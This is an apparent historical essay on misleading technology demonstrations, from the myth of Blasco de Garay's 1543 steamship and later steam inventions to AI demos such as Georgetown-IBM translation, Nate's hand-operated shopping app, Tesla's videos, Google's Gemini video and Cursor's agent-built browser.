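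A crew could instead tow the ship by rowing ahead of it in its boats. De Garay claimed that his wheels needed no more men than the boats did. Nobody seems to have tested this by putting the same men first in the boats and then at the wheels, although this comparison mattered most. Nobody at Barcelona kept the ship going for three hours either, to see whether Aguirre was right about exhaustion. Timing how quickly the crew could remove the wheels would also have shown whether the trouble with guns and anchors was serious.

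The refusal of August 1542 was too hasty, because it relied on a machine that everyone knew had been badly assembled. Less than a year later, a better version went about four times as fast on a slightly smaller ship. The final refusal is harder to judge. Fitting wheels to the whole fleet after an hour in Barcelona harbour would have been reckless. But a crew that had to move a real ship in and out of port could have tried one more device for a few weeks. The device would have cost 150 ducats, less than a third of what the Emperor had sent for the trials of 1542. The note on the petition gives no reason for the refusal, so the prince's advisers may have considered these points and decided against it, or they may have been busy with the war.

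### The letter of 1825

González, the Simancas archivist, dated his letter 27 August 1825, and Navarrete published it the following year. A nineteenth-century survey of pumps and engines, *A descriptive and historical account of hydraulic and other machines*, contains an English translation. Much of what González wrote is correct. He had the right date, ship (the *Trinidad*) and captain (Pedro de Scarza), and he correctly named the port the ship had come from and the chief witnesses. These details must have come from real documents, and they made the rest of the letter easy to believe.

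The rest is very different from what people wrote in the 1540s.

| | González in 1825 | The letters of the 1540s |
|---|---|---|
| What drove the ship | Wheels and a large cauldron of boiling water | Wheels and forty-odd men |
| Secrecy | De Garay would not explain the machine | He sent the Emperor a drawing in 1540 and offered to explain everything in person in 1543 |
| Rávago's opinion | An enemy of the project, who called it complicated, expensive and liable to explode | In favour, though he warned that it was hard work |
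| Rávago's speed | Two leagues in three hours | Three leagues in two hours |
| What followed | A promotion, 200,000 maravedis and expenses | A referral to the prince, then a refusal |

The promised sum, about 533 ducats, is more than all the money Rabaey can trace to de Garay personally in the previous four years. The promotion is even stranger, because he had no rank to be promoted from.

The mistake about speed may explain the mistake about Rávago. He gave the most generous estimate of any witness, three leagues in two hours, when de Garay himself claimed only about one league an hour. Somebody then swapped the two numbers, which cut Rávago's estimate to two leagues in three hours, well below everyone else's, and made him look hostile to the project. González, or whoever made his notes, could then have read Rávago's remark about hard work as a further attack. This is a guess, but it requires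 only one careless mistake.

González's most important change was to leave out the men. Readers of his letter believed that a boiler had done the work of forty labourers, so the men's work became **hidden labour**, human work that an audience takes for the work of a machine. People have made the same mistake about some AI systems, but usually because someone kept the workers out of sight during the demonstration. At Barcelona, anyone who went on board could see the men, and they were hidden only when González, an archivist, described the scene 282 years later.

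### Believers and sceptics

Navarrete was a respected historian, and Lindsay says in *History of Merchant Shipping and Ancient Commerce* (1876) that readers trusted the story because Navarrete was so accurate about other things. But Navarrete had not read the original papers for this story and relied on his friend González instead.

Other writers embellished the story as they repeated it. In a passage reproduced in Oreneta's *Blasco de Garay, su barco de vapor, y el tesorero Rávago*, Stuart, a historian of the steam engine, wrote that the Emperor watched at Barcelona and called Rávago the chancellor instead of the treasurer, though González had claimed neither. Even Lindsay, who rejected the claim that the ship had a steam engine, repeated that the Emperor had agreed to attend.

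Some people believed the story even though they noticed it was strange. Bennet Woodcroft, whose edition of Hero labelled the spinning ball a steam engine, found it extraordinary in *A sketch of the origin and progress of steam navigation* that such an invention had been forgotten. Lindsay used the same fact as evidence against the story, arguing that a successful steamship could hardly have been forgotten for so long. He added that an engine able to move 200 tons at three miles an hour would have been large even in his own day, and that de Garay could not have installed and removed one without people noticing. Anyone could have made both arguments in 1826 without visiting an archive.

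*A descriptive and historical account* shows how a false claim can attract reasonable-sounding support. It considers Spain a likely birthplace for the steamship because Columbus had found a patron there when nobody else would help him. It also suggests that de Garay came forward because the Emperor had just lost a large fleet off Algiers and would want ships that did not depend on the wind, but de Garay made his offer more than two years before the Algiers expedition sailed. The expedition actually delayed his work.

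The best-known sceptic was François Arago, a French astronomer who was promoting two of his countrymen, Salomon de Caus and Denis Papin, as inventors of the steam engine. He dismissed the Spanish document for three reasons: nobody had printed it in 1543, it did not prove that steam had moved the ship, and if steam had moved it, the engine was probably Hero's aeolipile, which was not new.

Arago was right to reject the claim, but his only good objection was that a cauldron of boiling water on a ship does not show what turned the wheels. Defenders of the story replied that Rávago would not have feared an explosion unless the boiler held steam under pressure, which was a fair answer as long as they could trust González's account of Rávago. Arago's other objections failed. The aeolipile was far too weak to move a ship, and he was wrong to demand printed evidence, because the printed account was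 false and the truth was in unprinted manuscripts.

*A descriptive and historical account* also objected to this last argument, saying that official records deserve more trust than private papers because people can check them. That principle is sound, but it protects against error only once someone has checked the records.

Meanwhile de Garay was becoming a hero. Spanish magazines ranked him with Columbus and accused foreigners of robbing Spain of the credit. In 1842 Honoré de Balzac based a play, *Les Ressources de Quinola*, on the dispute. In his preface he wrote of an inventor who sailed his ship at Barcelona and then sank it in front of 300,000 spectators, and he claimed to have guessed why. The play failed. In 1845 the Spanish navy named a paddle steamer after de Garay, and Barcelona planned a statue of him.

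### Three men check the archive

On 26 June 1849 the scholar Joaquín Rubió y Ors told the Academy of Letters in Barcelona that, according to the documents, men, not steam, had driven the ship. He was sorry to take credit for the steamship away from Spain, but he thought it absurd that history should record only what flatters a nation. He convinced the city, which dedicated the statue to a medieval admiral instead.

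Hardly anyone outside Barcelona seems to have noticed his lecture. It did not appear in print until 1862, and a history of the Spanish navy published in 1854 still named de Garay as the inventor of the steamship. Rabaey blames the small circulation of the lecturer's work and Spaniards' reluctance to give up a national glory.

In 1857 an English barrister, John MacGregor, went to Simancas to settle the matter. According to Lindsay, he got permission, after much difficulty, to read two of de Garay's letters but not to copy them. Both described wheels turned by men. In them de Garay also admitted that over a long period it was easier to move the ship with oars, which the enthusiastic reports from Barcelona do not mention. The official in charge of the papers told MacGregor that the steam claim was "un mensonge historique", a historical lie.

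MacGregor then went to Barcelona, where an engineer assured him that parts of de Garay's steam engine were still in the School of Artillery. MacGregor searched but found nothing. He later heard that another letter, which did mention the steamboat, was being kept secret in Madrid. He did not believe this, because a Spaniard with proof that his country had invented the steamship would have every reason to publish it. At Simancas, a German scholar named Bergenroth afterwards copied five documents about the trials, none of which mentioned steam power. Woodcroft made enquiries there, and he too came to reject the story, which had once puzzled him.

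Despite all this, two Spanish magazines printed the claim again in 1913, and one added that Charles V had promoted de Garay to command a large ship. The naval writer Manuel de Saralegui went back to the documents to refute them. He apparently did not know that Rubió y Ors had already done this more than sixty years earlier.

### Where did the boiler come from?

Nobody has found a document that explains how González came to say that the *Trinidad* carried a cauldron. Rubió y Ors thought that González had let an exaggerated love of his country blind him, and that Navarrete had received the evidence partly mutilated and partly misread. Saralegui accused González of inventing the story.

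García Tapia suggests more specifically that the steamship story grew out of the apparatus for making fresh water, one of the inventions in the offer of 1539. It was a large boiler that turned seawater into steam and condensed it again, and García Tapia says that de Garay tried it on a ship. An archivist with one paper about a boiler on a ship and another about wheels on a ship might well have combined the two.

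This would account for the cauldron, but not easily for the treasurer's fear of an explosion. A boiler for distilling water lets its steam out into a condenser, so he would have had little reason to fear one, and no letter that Rabaey or Bergenroth found mentions such a fear. Rávago's own letter also gives the number of men. A hurried copyist could have swapped the two and the three, but is much less likely to have overlooked the mention of fifty labourers.

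González most likely confused two machines and then, because he wanted the result to be true, interpreted everything else to fit. This can't have been entirely accidental, since at some point he had to decide that the men did not matter. Deliberate fraud would explain everything, including the generous reward, but González told his readers exactly where the documents were, which is risky for a forger. The risk was limited, though, because he ran the archive, and MacGregor still struggled to get in three decades later.

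## Have steam demonstrations misled the people who paid?

Neither Hero's aeolipile nor de Garay's ship misled a funder, so the evidence has to come from later machines. In the best-known cases, demonstrations misled funders less often than one might expect. Buyers and governments mostly withheld their money, in some cases from boats that ran. The clearest case of investors paying for something impossible is John Keely's motor, which was not a steam engine.

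The machines that disappointed can be sorted by why they failed. A machine fails in principle if no version of it could work, for example because it would have to make energy from nothing. It fails in engineering if the principle is sound but nobody can yet make the machine strong, light or reliable enough for the job. It fails in the market if it does the job but earns less than it costs.

| Machine | What the audience saw | Audience | What they did | At full scale |
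|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savery's pump, 1698–99 | A small working model | William III and the Royal Society | The King assented to a patent; the Society approved | Supplied large houses, but could not drain deep mines |
| Jouffroy's steamboat, 1783 | A run up the Saône at Lyon | A crowd, and the Academy in Paris by affidavit | The Academy withheld its support | Accounts conflict on how long the boat lasted |
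| Fitch's steamboats, 1787–90 | A trial, then a summer of passenger trips | Politicians, investors and passengers | Many investors left in 1791 | Ran well and lost money |
| Symington's *Charlotte Dundas*, 1803 | A tow of two loaded barges | Lord Dundas and a canal company | The company did not adopt it | Towed well but never entered regular service |
| Fulton's steamboat, 1807 | A trip from New York to Albany and back | His partner and the public | Passengers bought tickets | Ran until 1814 |
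| Redheffer's machine, 1812–13 | A wheel that seemed to turn by itself | Paying visitors and government inspectors | Visitors paid; the inspectors exposed it | Impossible |
| Keely's motor, 1870s–1898 | Machines supposedly driven by a new force | Investors | They paid for over twenty years | Impossible |

### Savery's pump

Thomas Savery, an English inventor, built a steam pump without a piston. Steam filled a closed vessel, and cold water running over the outside condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed water up a pipe into the vessel, and fresh steam forced that water higher through a second pipe. Two vessels working in turn kept the stream steady.

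According to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, Savery showed a model to William III at Hampton Court in 1698 and received his patent soon afterwards. He ran a small model for the Royal Society in June 1699. Nothing suggests that the King or the Society bought an engine because of what they saw. The King assented to a 14-year patent and then to an act of Parliament that extended it by 21 years, neither of which cost the Crown anything.

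Savery needed mine owners to buy his engine, but he conceded in *The Miner's Friend*, his sales book of 1702, that many of them thought it useless. Other inventors had let them down so often, he wrote, that they would believe nothing without a demonstration. He demonstrated his pumps that year at his London workshop, where anyone could see them on Wednesday and Saturday afternoons.

The possible savings were large. Savery described a Cornish mine that raised water 54 feet with three sets of hand pumps, at a cost of 42 shillings a day for 36 men working in shifts. A small Savery pump cost between £150 and £200. If it had replaced those men, it would have paid for itself in about three months, not counting coal and repairs. But a mine owner could lose much more than the price of the pump, because the engine had to stand in the shaft within about 25 feet of the water, and a boiler that burst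 there might kill the miners and leave the mine to flood. Without that risk, these figures would have justified trying a pump even at poor odds of success.

A small model hides this danger. The steam has to support the column of water above it, and each 34 feet of water needs one more atmosphere of pressure. Suppose a model pushes water up 6 feet and a full-sized engine, ten times larger in every dimension, pushes it up 60. The pressure is then ten times higher. The stress in the wall of a round vessel is roughly

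stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness

Radius and thickness have both grown tenfold, so their effects cancel out, and the metal in the large engine bears ten times the stress of the metal in the model. A small vessel, however, has more surface for its volume, so it wastes a larger share of its steam heating the walls. Savery's audiences therefore saw a machine that looked safer than the real engine would be and, if anything, less fuel-efficient.

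Savery knew that the strength of its parts limited his engine. In an imaginary conversation with a miner, he wrote that the engine's force was practically unlimited and could raise water 1,000 feet, if anyone could make the parts strong enough to hold it. For deep mines, he proposed a chain of engines, each lifting the water 60 to 80 feet to the next. A mine 240 feet deep would then need three or four engines underground, each with two boilers, two fires and somebody to tend them. A single engine near the bottom, lifting the water all the way, would need steam at about seven and a half times atmospheric pressure.

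*A descriptive and historical account of hydraulic and other machines* quotes John Desaguliers, a physics lecturer who knew Savery, on what he saw happen at such pressures. He reported that Savery's steam at the York Buildings waterworks in London was eight or ten times stronger than common air, and that it melted ordinary solder and blew open the joints. Desaguliers thought the engine worked very well for gentlemen's houses but failed for mines and towns, which needed a lot of water raised very high. The same history calls it astonishing that Savery never fitted a safety valve. At Wednesbury in Staffordshire, perhaps in 1705, one of his engines broke to pieces while its owners were trying to clear a flooded site.

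Thomas Savery's biographer Christopher Lindsey, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Thomas Savery*, doubts that Savery sold any engines for mines. But a writer of 1717, quoted in Science Museum Group's *Copper plate engraving of Savery's single engine*, reported that the engine Savery built at Campden House in Kensington in 1712 had never left the house short of water. That engine ran for 18 years. *Age of Invention Sweet on Savery* argues that historians underrate him, and points out that people kept using his design for decades, especially on the Continent.

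The principle of Savery's engine was sound, and the engineering failed only for the hardest use, draining mines. Mine owners were right to refuse it, but the householders who bought one got what they paid for. Investors in the patent did well because it covered every engine that raised water by fire, including Newcomen's much better one. They could not have learned that from a demonstration. After Savery died in 1715, the company that held the patent charged some users as much as £420 a year.

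### The French steamboats

Unlike a mine pump, a steamboat has to carry its engine and fuel. In 1753 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli won a prize from the French Academy of Sciences for work on moving ships without wind. According to Figuier's *Histoire des principales découvertes scientifiques modernes*, Bernoulli calculated that a large Newcomen engine of 20 to 25 horsepower would move a ship at little more than two knots, and concluded that steam had no advantage over oars. The British Admiralty had already rejected Jonathan Hulls's plan for a tug with a Newcomen engine, and Figuier thinks it was right to do so.

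James Watt's engine made those judgements out of date. It condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot, and by Figuier's account it used a quarter of the fuel. Its development also shows how long it can take to get from a successful test to a working engine. Watt thought of the separate condenser on a walk in 1765 and tested it the next day with a brass syringe. The test worked, but he needed another 11 years to produce a working prototype, according to *July 2, 1698* (2018), a short history from the American Physical Society.

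In the mid-1770s, a group of investors in Paris had to choose between two plans for a steamboat. Constantin Périer, a famous engine builder, had worked out the power he needed from the effort of horses towing a boat along a canal. The young Marquis de Jouffroy objected that an engine pushing against water would need about three times as much. He was right that it would need more, because water gives way under a paddle, whereas a towpath stays firm under a horse. The investors chose Périer for his reputation. His one-horsepower engine could barely hold the boat against the gentle current of the Seine, and they gave up at once.

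The funders had paid for a test of Périer's arithmetic and very little else. Charles V had made the same mistake in 1542, when he abandoned de Garay's wheels after a trial of a badly assembled set. In both cases someone had pointed out a fault that a better machine might avoid, but the funder treated one poor machine as the best anyone could build.

Jouffroy went home to eastern France and had a coppersmith hammer a cylinder out of sheet copper. In the summer of 1776 he ran a 40-foot boat on the river Doubs, driven by hinged flaps that opened to push and folded to return. The flaps worked at low speed, but once the boat was moving quickly, the water held them shut. A spectator who watched only the first minute or two would have missed the fault. Jouffroy replaced the flaps with paddle wheels.

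On 15 July 1783 Jouffroy's much larger boat steamed up the Saône at Lyon in front of a cheering crowd. According to the University of Houston's *The First Steamboat*, the pounding of the engine began to break up the hull after 15 minutes, but Jouffroy eased the boat to the bank before anyone noticed, bowed, and sent affidavits of his success to Paris. According to New Advent, an online Catholic encyclopedia, the boat travelled at six miles an hour against the current and then ran on the river for 16 months. Both accounts could be true if Jouffroy repaired the hull, but neither mentions repairs.

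The French government had promised a 15-year monopoly to whoever first succeeded, and Jouffroy wanted it. The Academy withheld its endorsement. New Advent suggests that Périer was jealous, and calls the stated reason, that the trial had not taken place in Paris, an excuse. The trial's location was a poor reason to disbelieve the people of Lyon. Still, BoatNews' *The Pyroscaphe or the birth of the steamboat* reports that the Academy told Jouffroy to repeat the run on the Seine in front of its own commissioners, and a second run was needed if the hull really had started to break up. Jouffroy had already spent a fortune and could not pay for one. An official who wanted to know whether the boat worked could have offered to share the cost.

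Jouffroy's fifteen minutes on the Saône established a capability and gave some reason to think that a useful steamboat was feasible. But the hull, if the story is true, was evidence that he did not yet have one. The University of Houston account goes too far in concluding that he had proved the steamboat feasible long before Fulton.

### Fitch and Symington

John Fitch's boats ran for much longer. Fitch, an American clockmaker and silversmith, persuaded several state legislatures to grant him 14-year monopolies on steamboats, and used these to attract investors in Philadelphia. He tested his first successful boat on the Delaware River on 22 August 1787, while delegates to the Constitutional Convention watched. In the summer of 1790, a better boat carried up to 30 paying passengers at a time between Philadelphia and Burlington, New Jersey. It travelled at six to eight miles an hour and covered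 at least 1,300 miles that season. Fitch claimed that it often went 500 miles without a breakdown.

Fitch's boat was close to deployable. It was reliable enough to keep a timetable, but it cost more to run than its passengers paid, on a short route that coaches also served. In 1791 the new federal government gave Fitch a patent on his own design instead of the broad monopoly he wanted, and gave patents to three rivals on the same day. Many of his investors then left. They had been right that the machine would work but had misjudged the business, and they could not have learned about the problems with fares and patent law from the trial of 1787.

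Lord Dundas, governor of the company that ran the Forth and Clyde Canal, hired the Scottish engineer William Symington to build a steam tug that could replace the canal's horses. In March 1803 Symington's *Charlotte Dundas* towed two 70-ton barges about 19 miles in nine and a quarter hours, against a wind that stopped every other boat on the canal. The demonstration was hard to fault, because it used a full-sized boat with a real load in bad weather.

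The canal company still declined, mainly because it feared that the wash would wear away the banks. A single tow could not show whether it would, because banks wear away over months. Another possible buyer, the Duke of Bridgewater, had died a few days before the trial, and the plan to build tugs for his canal was dropped after his death. Symington never recovered all the money he had spent. The boat lay in a backwater until it was broken up in 1861.

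### What had changed by 1807

In August 1807 Robert Fulton's boat steamed from New York to Albany and back, about 150 miles each way, in 62 hours, or roughly five miles an hour. Anyone judging by speed alone would have chosen Fitch's boat, which was faster but had already failed.

Fulton had a better engine, a Watt engine made in Birmingham. Britain would not let Fitch have one, so he and a clockmaker, Henry Voigt, had to design their own. Fulton also had a route that many people wanted to travel. Sailing boats going up the Hudson depended on the wind and could take several days, so a boat that reached Albany in 32 hours offered travellers something they could not already get. Fulton's partner, Robert Livingston, was rich and had obtained a monopoly of steam navigation from the New York legislature.

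All of this changed at once, so it is difficult to say what mattered most. The monopoly cannot have been enough on its own, since Fitch held state monopolies during his 1790 season and still lost money. But it was worth a great deal. Because of it, a competitor, John Stevens, could not run his steamboat *Phoenix* profitably in New York, and in 1809 he sent it out into the open Atlantic to reach the Delaware. After about 1815 steamboats also spread on the Thames, where at least 80 ran at one time or another over the next 25 years.

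In his patent, Fulton acknowledged the three decades of work before him and did not claim to have invented the steamboat. His demonstration voyage of 1807 used the same boat on the same river, and covered the same full distance, as the service he meant to sell, so passengers who watched it needed to infer little about the next trip.

### A man upstairs

Fulton also exposed a fraud. In 1812 Charles Redheffer was charging people in Philadelphia to see a machine that he claimed could run forever without fuel and drive other machinery. When he asked the government for money, it sent inspectors. They saw that the gear teeth were worn on the wrong side, which meant that the smaller device the machine was supposed to be driving was actually driving the machine.

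Redheffer built another machine in New York. Fulton went to see it in 1813 and noticed that it sped up and slowed down on every turn, as a hand-cranked wheel does. He traced the drive to a room on the floor above, where a man sat turning a crank. Some AI companies have since hidden human labour in much the same way. But Redheffer's visitors had paid only for a ticket, and the government, which might have lost far more, had inspected the gears first.

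From 1872 John Keely of Philadelphia claimed to have found a new force that he could release from water and air. He called it "etheric" and later explained it by sympathetic vibration. His supporters formed the Keely Motor Company. By the usual accounts, they put in about a million dollars in the early years, and Clara Jessup Moore, a wealthy widow, gave him at least $100,000 more. John Jacob Astor IV, one of the richest men in America, also invested. Keely showed them machines that turned, lifted weights and registered enormous pressures. When shareholders asked for a motor they could sell, he said he needed to do more research.

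Keely died in 1898 without producing one. Moore's son took over the laboratory. Investigators who searched it found tubes hidden in the walls and under the floor, and a steel sphere of about three tons in the basement. They concluded that Keely had run his machines on compressed air. Some of his supporters disputed this, but nobody got the motor to work without him.

These investors needed to know where the energy came from. More demonstrations would not have helped, since Keely could have given one every week. They could have found out by moving the machine to a bare room in somebody else's building and running it there for a day. If Keely had refused to allow such a test, that would have been informative too.

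### Counting the mistakes

Keely's investors and whoever paid for the pump at Wednesbury believed too much. Périer's backers gave up too soon. The French Academy and the Scottish canal company may have too, though both had a reasonable concern that one good run could not remove. The mine owners who refused Savery and the inspectors who caught Redheffer were right. Fitch's investors fit none of these groups, because the boat they paid for worked.

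The inventors often paid much of the bill themselves, so the funders' losses are easy to overstate. De Garay used his own money, Savery spent heavily on training workmen, Jouffroy ruined himself financially, and Symington went unpaid. If these demonstrations misled anyone about how close a useful machine was, they often misled the inventor.

These cases don't show how often demonstrations mislead funders, because they are the ones that became famous. Even good purchases are often missing, since a mine owner who watched a pump in 1720, bought it and was satisfied left little to write about. To estimate the rate, a historian would have to start with a list drawn up before the results were known, such as every steam patent granted in England in the eighteenth century, and trace what happened to each machine and the money invested in it.

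## Which AI demonstrations have misled people, and by what means?

Inspectors caught Redheffer by looking at the wear on his gears. People who watch an AI demonstration rarely see such revealing evidence. They see a screen, a video or the outside of a robot, which can look the same whether software or a person did the work, and whether or not an editor cut out the failures.

In the best-known cases, developers chose material their system was built to handle, used people to do the machine's work, edited the footage, or announced more than they had achieved. Only one of the AI demonstrations below, that of the shopping app Nate, led to charges of defrauding investors, which the app's founder denies.

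### Sentences chosen to fit

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. One read, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute and had organised the project with IBM, reportedly said the experiment had "definitely established" that machine translation was feasible. He expected it to be a reality in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

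*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains how the system worked. Its dictionary held 250 Russian words, stems and endings, each with one or two English translations and a set of code numbers. Six rules used the codes to choose between translations and to decide whether to swap neighbouring words. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can belong to the Russian word for "coal" or "angle". Its code made the computer check the next ending and print "angle" for *-a* or "coal" for *-ya*. A code on the ending *-a* then added "of" and moved it to the front, producing "of angle".

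The computer had not stored whole translations, although some rival researchers suspected it had. But the team had designed the dictionary around the sentences it was going to show. Most of the sixty or so sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns (for example, "Starch is produced out of potatoes"). About twenty covered law, politics and other subjects, and reporters liked these best. Hutchins judges that with a larger dictionary the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same kind, but that the general sentences depended on dictionary entries made specially for them. The team included no questions, negatives or sentences with more than one clause.

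Newspapers reported the small vocabulary, so nobody hid the scale of the experiment, but readers could not easily tell how much harder the task would become as the vocabulary grew. According to one newspaper, Dostert thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration used one rule for about every 42 dictionary entries, so he expected each rule to cover nearly five times as many, in much freer language. The system also resolved ambiguities by looking at neighbouring entries, and the number of possible ordered pairs of neighbours rises from 62,500 with 250 entries to 400 million with 20,000. Most of those pairs would never occur or would cause no trouble, but the number that caused trouble would probably grow much faster than the dictionary.

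After the demonstration, Georgetown received no official support until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation gave it a grant with money that came from the Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a friend of Dostert's. At the time, Soviet interest in machine translation seemed to have prompted the grant. But Soviet researchers had seen the reports from New York, and by early 1956 they had a prototype much like the American one. The demonstration may therefore have helped win the grant partly by encouraging Soviet work. Georgetown's enlarged team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

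Hutchins thinks sponsors were too generous over the next decade. When the results disappointed them, they appointed a committee, ALPAC, which reported in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". American funding for the field then largely ended.

One of ALPAC's main arguments was that the output of later Georgetown systems needed heavy correction, although the 1954 output had needed none. The comparison was unfair because the 1954 team had picked its own sentences, whereas the later systems had to translate unprepared text. The 1954 demonstration had first led funders to expect too much, and it then made more honest work look like a decline. ALPAC also based its verdict on evidence about the cost and quality of human translation.

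### People doing the machine's work

Nate was a New York start-up whose app offered to complete a purchase from any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI chose the size, filled in the address and paid. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*), the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand.

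These are allegations, and Saniger pleaded not guilty (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). In mid-2026, *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described the case as still heading towards trial, with a court conference due on 5 November.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, has also sued Saniger. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) describes one venture capital fund that appears to have been quite careful. An employee of the fund successfully bought something through the app, then asked for the failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time, and more than 99 per cent of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. The fund invested $4 million in April 2020. Another fund had invested the same amount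 a week earlier, after Saniger said that an order took only 10 seconds on average.

Investors invested about $34 million more in a round that closed in June 2021. The SEC alleges that in the same month an employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero", and that Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. It says he gave them the email addresses of "VIP" investors so that workers could quickly complete any orders these investors placed later. An investor who tried the app privately would therefore still have seen a staged demonstration. Prosecutors add that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the real rate and told employees the figures were a trade secret.

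A customer buying shoes might not care whether a person or a program placed the order, but an investor had to, because paying people to place orders has very different costs from running a program. The fund's test purchase could show that an order would arrive, but not who had placed it. A better test would have been to place several hundred orders at once from accounts Nate did not recognise, because a call centre would probably have fallen behind. The fund could also have asked to watch the dashboard for an afternoon.

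Many start-ups do a job by hand before they automate it, which is fine if investors know. Nate hired data scientists, and by late 2021 it had built simpler programs, or "bots", that completed a significant share of orders. But Saniger had told investors that the AI already worked. In June 2022 the news site The Information published an article questioning Nate's use of AI. The company could not complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost almost all of their investment.

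Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is a milder case. At a Tesla event in a film studio near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024, Optimus robots walked through the crowd, served drinks, played games and chatted with guests. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not make clear in his presentation how much people were controlling the robots remotely. Some guests suspected human involvement because the conversation sounded natural, and when one of them asked, the voice from the robot admitted that a human was assisting it. Bloomberg reported within days that staff had controlled some of the robots' actions remotely, although the robots used AI to walk.

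There is little sign that the robots fooled investors. Tesla's shares fell by almost 9 per cent the next day, mainly because the company had said so little about its planned robotaxi. The event was still reasonable evidence that the robots' hands were dexterous enough to pour a drink under remote control, but it did not show that software could decide what to pour or for whom.

### Edited footage

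In October 2016 Tesla released a video of one of its cars driving through streets and along a highway to the company's headquarters, then parking itself. In an opening caption, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had just begun selling "Full Self-Driving Capability" for $3,000, on top of $5,000 for its enhanced driver-assistance package, but it had not finished the self-driving software.

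In 2022, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash and described how the company had made the video. Reuters published his account in January 2023. The team had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, and drivers had taken over during practice runs. While trying to film the car parking with nobody inside, the team crashed a test car into a fence. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy in 2016.

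On that account, Tesla was making a claim about feasibility. The caption described a capability, and a customer reading it beside a price list could easily have expected that capability to be ready for deployment. The video did not mention the mapped route or the practice runs, and knowing about them would have helped that customer see the difference.

A diligent customer could have found evidence of the system's limits almost six years before Elluswamy's testimony became widely known. Tesla had to report its autonomous tests on public roads to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which published the 2016 figures early in 2017. Tesla reported driving 550 miles, during which the driver took over or the system switched off 182 times, about once every three miles.

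The truck maker Nikola went further than Tesla, whose car had at least driven the route. As Quinn Emanuel recount, Nikola released a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling down a slope. The video therefore did not show that the truck could drive under its own power. The company agreed to pay $125 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them.

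In December 2023, Google introduced its new AI model, Gemini, with a video of a person drawing a duck, hiding a ball under a cup and playing rock, paper, scissors while Gemini seemed to watch and comment aloud. The day after the video came out, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that the interaction had not happened live. Google confirmed to her that it had given Gemini typed prompts and still images from the footage.

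Google had published many of the prompts in a blog post, and they make the tasks look considerably easier than they do in the video. In the video, Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors from a few hand movements. In the blog post, the team shows it pictures of all three gestures together, asks what the person is doing and adds a hint that it is a game. When the team asks whether some drawings of planets are in the right order, it also tells Gemini to consider their distance from the sun.

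In a note under the video, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. This suggested that the video showed a real conversation with the pauses removed. Gemini had not been following live video or listening to speech, the most impressive things it seemed to do, but viewers had no reason to suspect this. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what people could build with Gemini. By the following May, Google was showing a prototype that could talk about live video.

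Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose by about 5 per cent the day after the launch. Investors had also seen Gemini's test scores, so the video may have contributed little to the rise.

### Claims that outran the work

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, announced on 14 January 2026 that a group of its AI agents had spent close to a week building a web browser "from scratch" and had written more than a million lines of code. The announcement included a short video of the browser and a link to the code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and his post received more than six million views, according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

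Two days later, a developer using the name embedding-shapes published *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026). The developer had tried to compile the code into a runnable program and got 34 errors. None of the 100 most recent saved versions compiled cleanly either. Cursor had supplied no instructions and had not identified any version that worked. The developer conceded that Cursor had never explicitly claimed the browser worked, but thought the announcement gave that impression.

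Others questioned Truell's claim that the part of the browser that draws pages was written "from scratch". That claim covered the code that reads HTML, the language of web pages, and a custom engine for running JavaScript, which makes pages interactive. A forum user called nindalf checked the list of outside components and found html5ever and cssparser, which belong to Servo, a browser engine written by people. The list also included rquickjs, which connects a program to an existing JavaScript engine. nindalf concluded that Cursor's browser was "just servo" with extra steps.

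Cursor soon added build instructions. The programmer Simon Willison followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window (Willison 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Google's home page and his own blog were legible, though a huge plus sign appeared beside a search button. He took such faults as evidence that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine, because a mature engine would not produce them. The browser had borrowed important parts, but nindalf went too far in dismissing the rest.

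Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, answered the criticisms in an interview that Willison (2026) summarised in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. Lin said the agents had chosen most of the components themselves, as he had never told them how much to build, and should perhaps have written some of them, such as the page layout library. One agent had brought in the borrowed JavaScript engine as a stopgap while others were still writing their own, and JavaScript was switched off in any case. Lin said he wanted to study how large numbers of agents could work together and had never meant to make a browser for the public.

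He also explained that he let the agents introduce small errors, which they usually fixed within a few changes, because requiring every change to compile would have made them wait for one another. This accounts for the failed builds better than it may seem to, because the project had accumulated nearly 30,000 saved changes, and when the agents were making thousands an hour, 100 versions would cover only a few minutes. But if there is always an error somewhere, nobody who downloads the latest version can run it. Cursor could have avoided most of the trouble by preparing one working version before the announcement.

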